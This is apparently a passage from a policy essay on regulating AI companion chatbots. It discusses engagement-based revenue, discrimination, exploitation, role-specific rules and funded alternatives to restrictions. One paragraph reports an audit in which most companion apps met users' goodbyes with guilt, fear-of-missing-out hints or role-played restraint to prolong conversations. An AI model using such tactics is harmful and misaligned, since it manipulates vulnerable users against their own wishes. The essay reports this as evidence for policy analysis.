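Companies can also earn money from users' attachment. Muldoon and Parke describe Replika advertisements aimed at lonely men and people who had experienced childhood trauma. They cite an investment firm's estimate that companion apps earn about three cents per hour of use from subscriptions, and that advertising could raise this fivefold. At the current rate, someone who talks to a companion for two hours a day brings in about $22 a year, compared with less than $2 for someone who talks for ten minutes a day. A company that cured a user's loneliness might lose most of its income from that user.

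*Are AI Companions Creating A Novel Form of Discrimination?* (Uğuz, 2026) compares the effect of apps designed to maximise engagement to indirect discrimination, in which a rule that looks neutral puts one group at an unjustified disadvantage. Such an app treats all users alike but may profit most from those who are grieving, isolated or mentally ill. The paper cites the Stanford study of Character.AI users in support, but that study did not show that isolated people fare worse than others from the same use. Careless restrictions could also discriminate indirectly. A time cap, for example, applies to everyone but may mostly affect people who have nobody else.

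The evidence of manipulation itself is better. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes an audit in which five of six major companion apps responded to users' goodbyes with tactics such as guilt, hints that the user would miss something, or role-played physical restraint. These tactics kept people talking longer. Banning them would take away little that an isolated user would want to keep.

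A ban on AI companionship is harder to defend on the grounds that it exploits users. A shop that overcharges stranded travellers for water exploits them, but closing it would leave them without water. If a companion exploits a lonely man but still makes him better off, better terms would help him more than a ban. If it makes him worse off, the case for removing it is much stronger, but largely because of the harm rather than the exploitation.

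The charge also fits some products better than others. Most people who seek emotional support from AI get it from general assistants, but Muldoon and Parke leave these out of their analysis because the companies that make them have markedly different financial incentives. Vecchione and colleagues disagree, arguing that general assistants are also built to keep people engaged. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* proposes separating emotional conversations from engagement metrics, so that a company would not count a longer conversation about grief as a success.

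Rules could instead vary with the role a chatbot plays. *Frictionless Love* (2026) suggests stricter requirements for roles with a higher risk of dependence, such as romantic partners. A user who wants a study coach would be unaffected, but a very lonely person may most value the role with the greatest risk. Strict requirements should therefore cover how a chatbot partner behaves, rather than whether an adult may have one.

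### Machines for the poor, people for the rich

A world in which rich people have therapists and friends while poor people have chatbots could look unjust even if the chatbots helped. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) warns of a two-tier system in which affluent people combine human and AI advice and others have only the AI. People with nobody to check the AI's advice would then suffer most from its errors. If cheap chatbots make the shortage of care less visible, governments may also feel less pressure to fix it, though nobody has yet shown that this happens.

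An obvious objection to restricting chatbots is that it does not give users access to a therapist. *A Conditional Companion* (2026), which studied people with mental health disorders who used AI for support, concludes that an imperfect system is better than nothing and that using one is rational when waits for care are long. But the study included only people who already used AI this way, so it is weak evidence that chatbots were better than nothing.

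Vecchione and colleagues describe the problem as a "deficit of options" rather than a lack of information. Their participants knew the risks and continued because care was unavailable, too expensive or embarrassing to seek. One could not afford $200, or even a reduced rate from an online therapy company. Warning labels can do little for such people, but cheaper care might do more. *AI Chatbots or Human Therapists?* (2025) found in both of its samples that the best predictor of people's intention to see a therapist was how affordable they thought therapy was. This fits what Vecchione's participants described, though the study measured intentions, and people who can afford therapy may differ in other ways.

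It may seem to follow that lawmakers should pair every limit with a funded alternative. The first example can test this. Suppose a befriending scheme makes each of the 200 isolated users 0.2 points better off, whether or not the company limits the chatbot. Leaving aside what the scheme costs, the totals are:

| Policy | Everyone counts equally | Isolated users count double |
|---|---|---|
| Limit alone | +20 | −40 |
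| Limit with befriending | +60 | +40 |
| Befriending alone | +40 | +80 |

When isolated users count double, the limit does badly on its own. Pairing it with the scheme fixes this, but funding the scheme without the limit does better still. Allcott and colleagues make a related point about spending revenue from sweetened-drink taxes on services for poor families, as Philadelphia does with preschool places. If the services are worth funding, a government should fund them with or without the tax. Pairing the limit with the scheme makes more sense if people would ignore the scheme while the chatbot was available, or if voters would fund the scheme only alongside the limit.

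The alternative also has to suit the user. Subsidised therapy, for example, would not replace a companion that someone talks to every night. Funding for the alternative can also end, as it did for the American crisis line's LGBTQ service, while the restriction stays in force. A lawmaker who justifies a restriction by promising other help could make that help available first, and write the law so that the restriction ends if the funding does.
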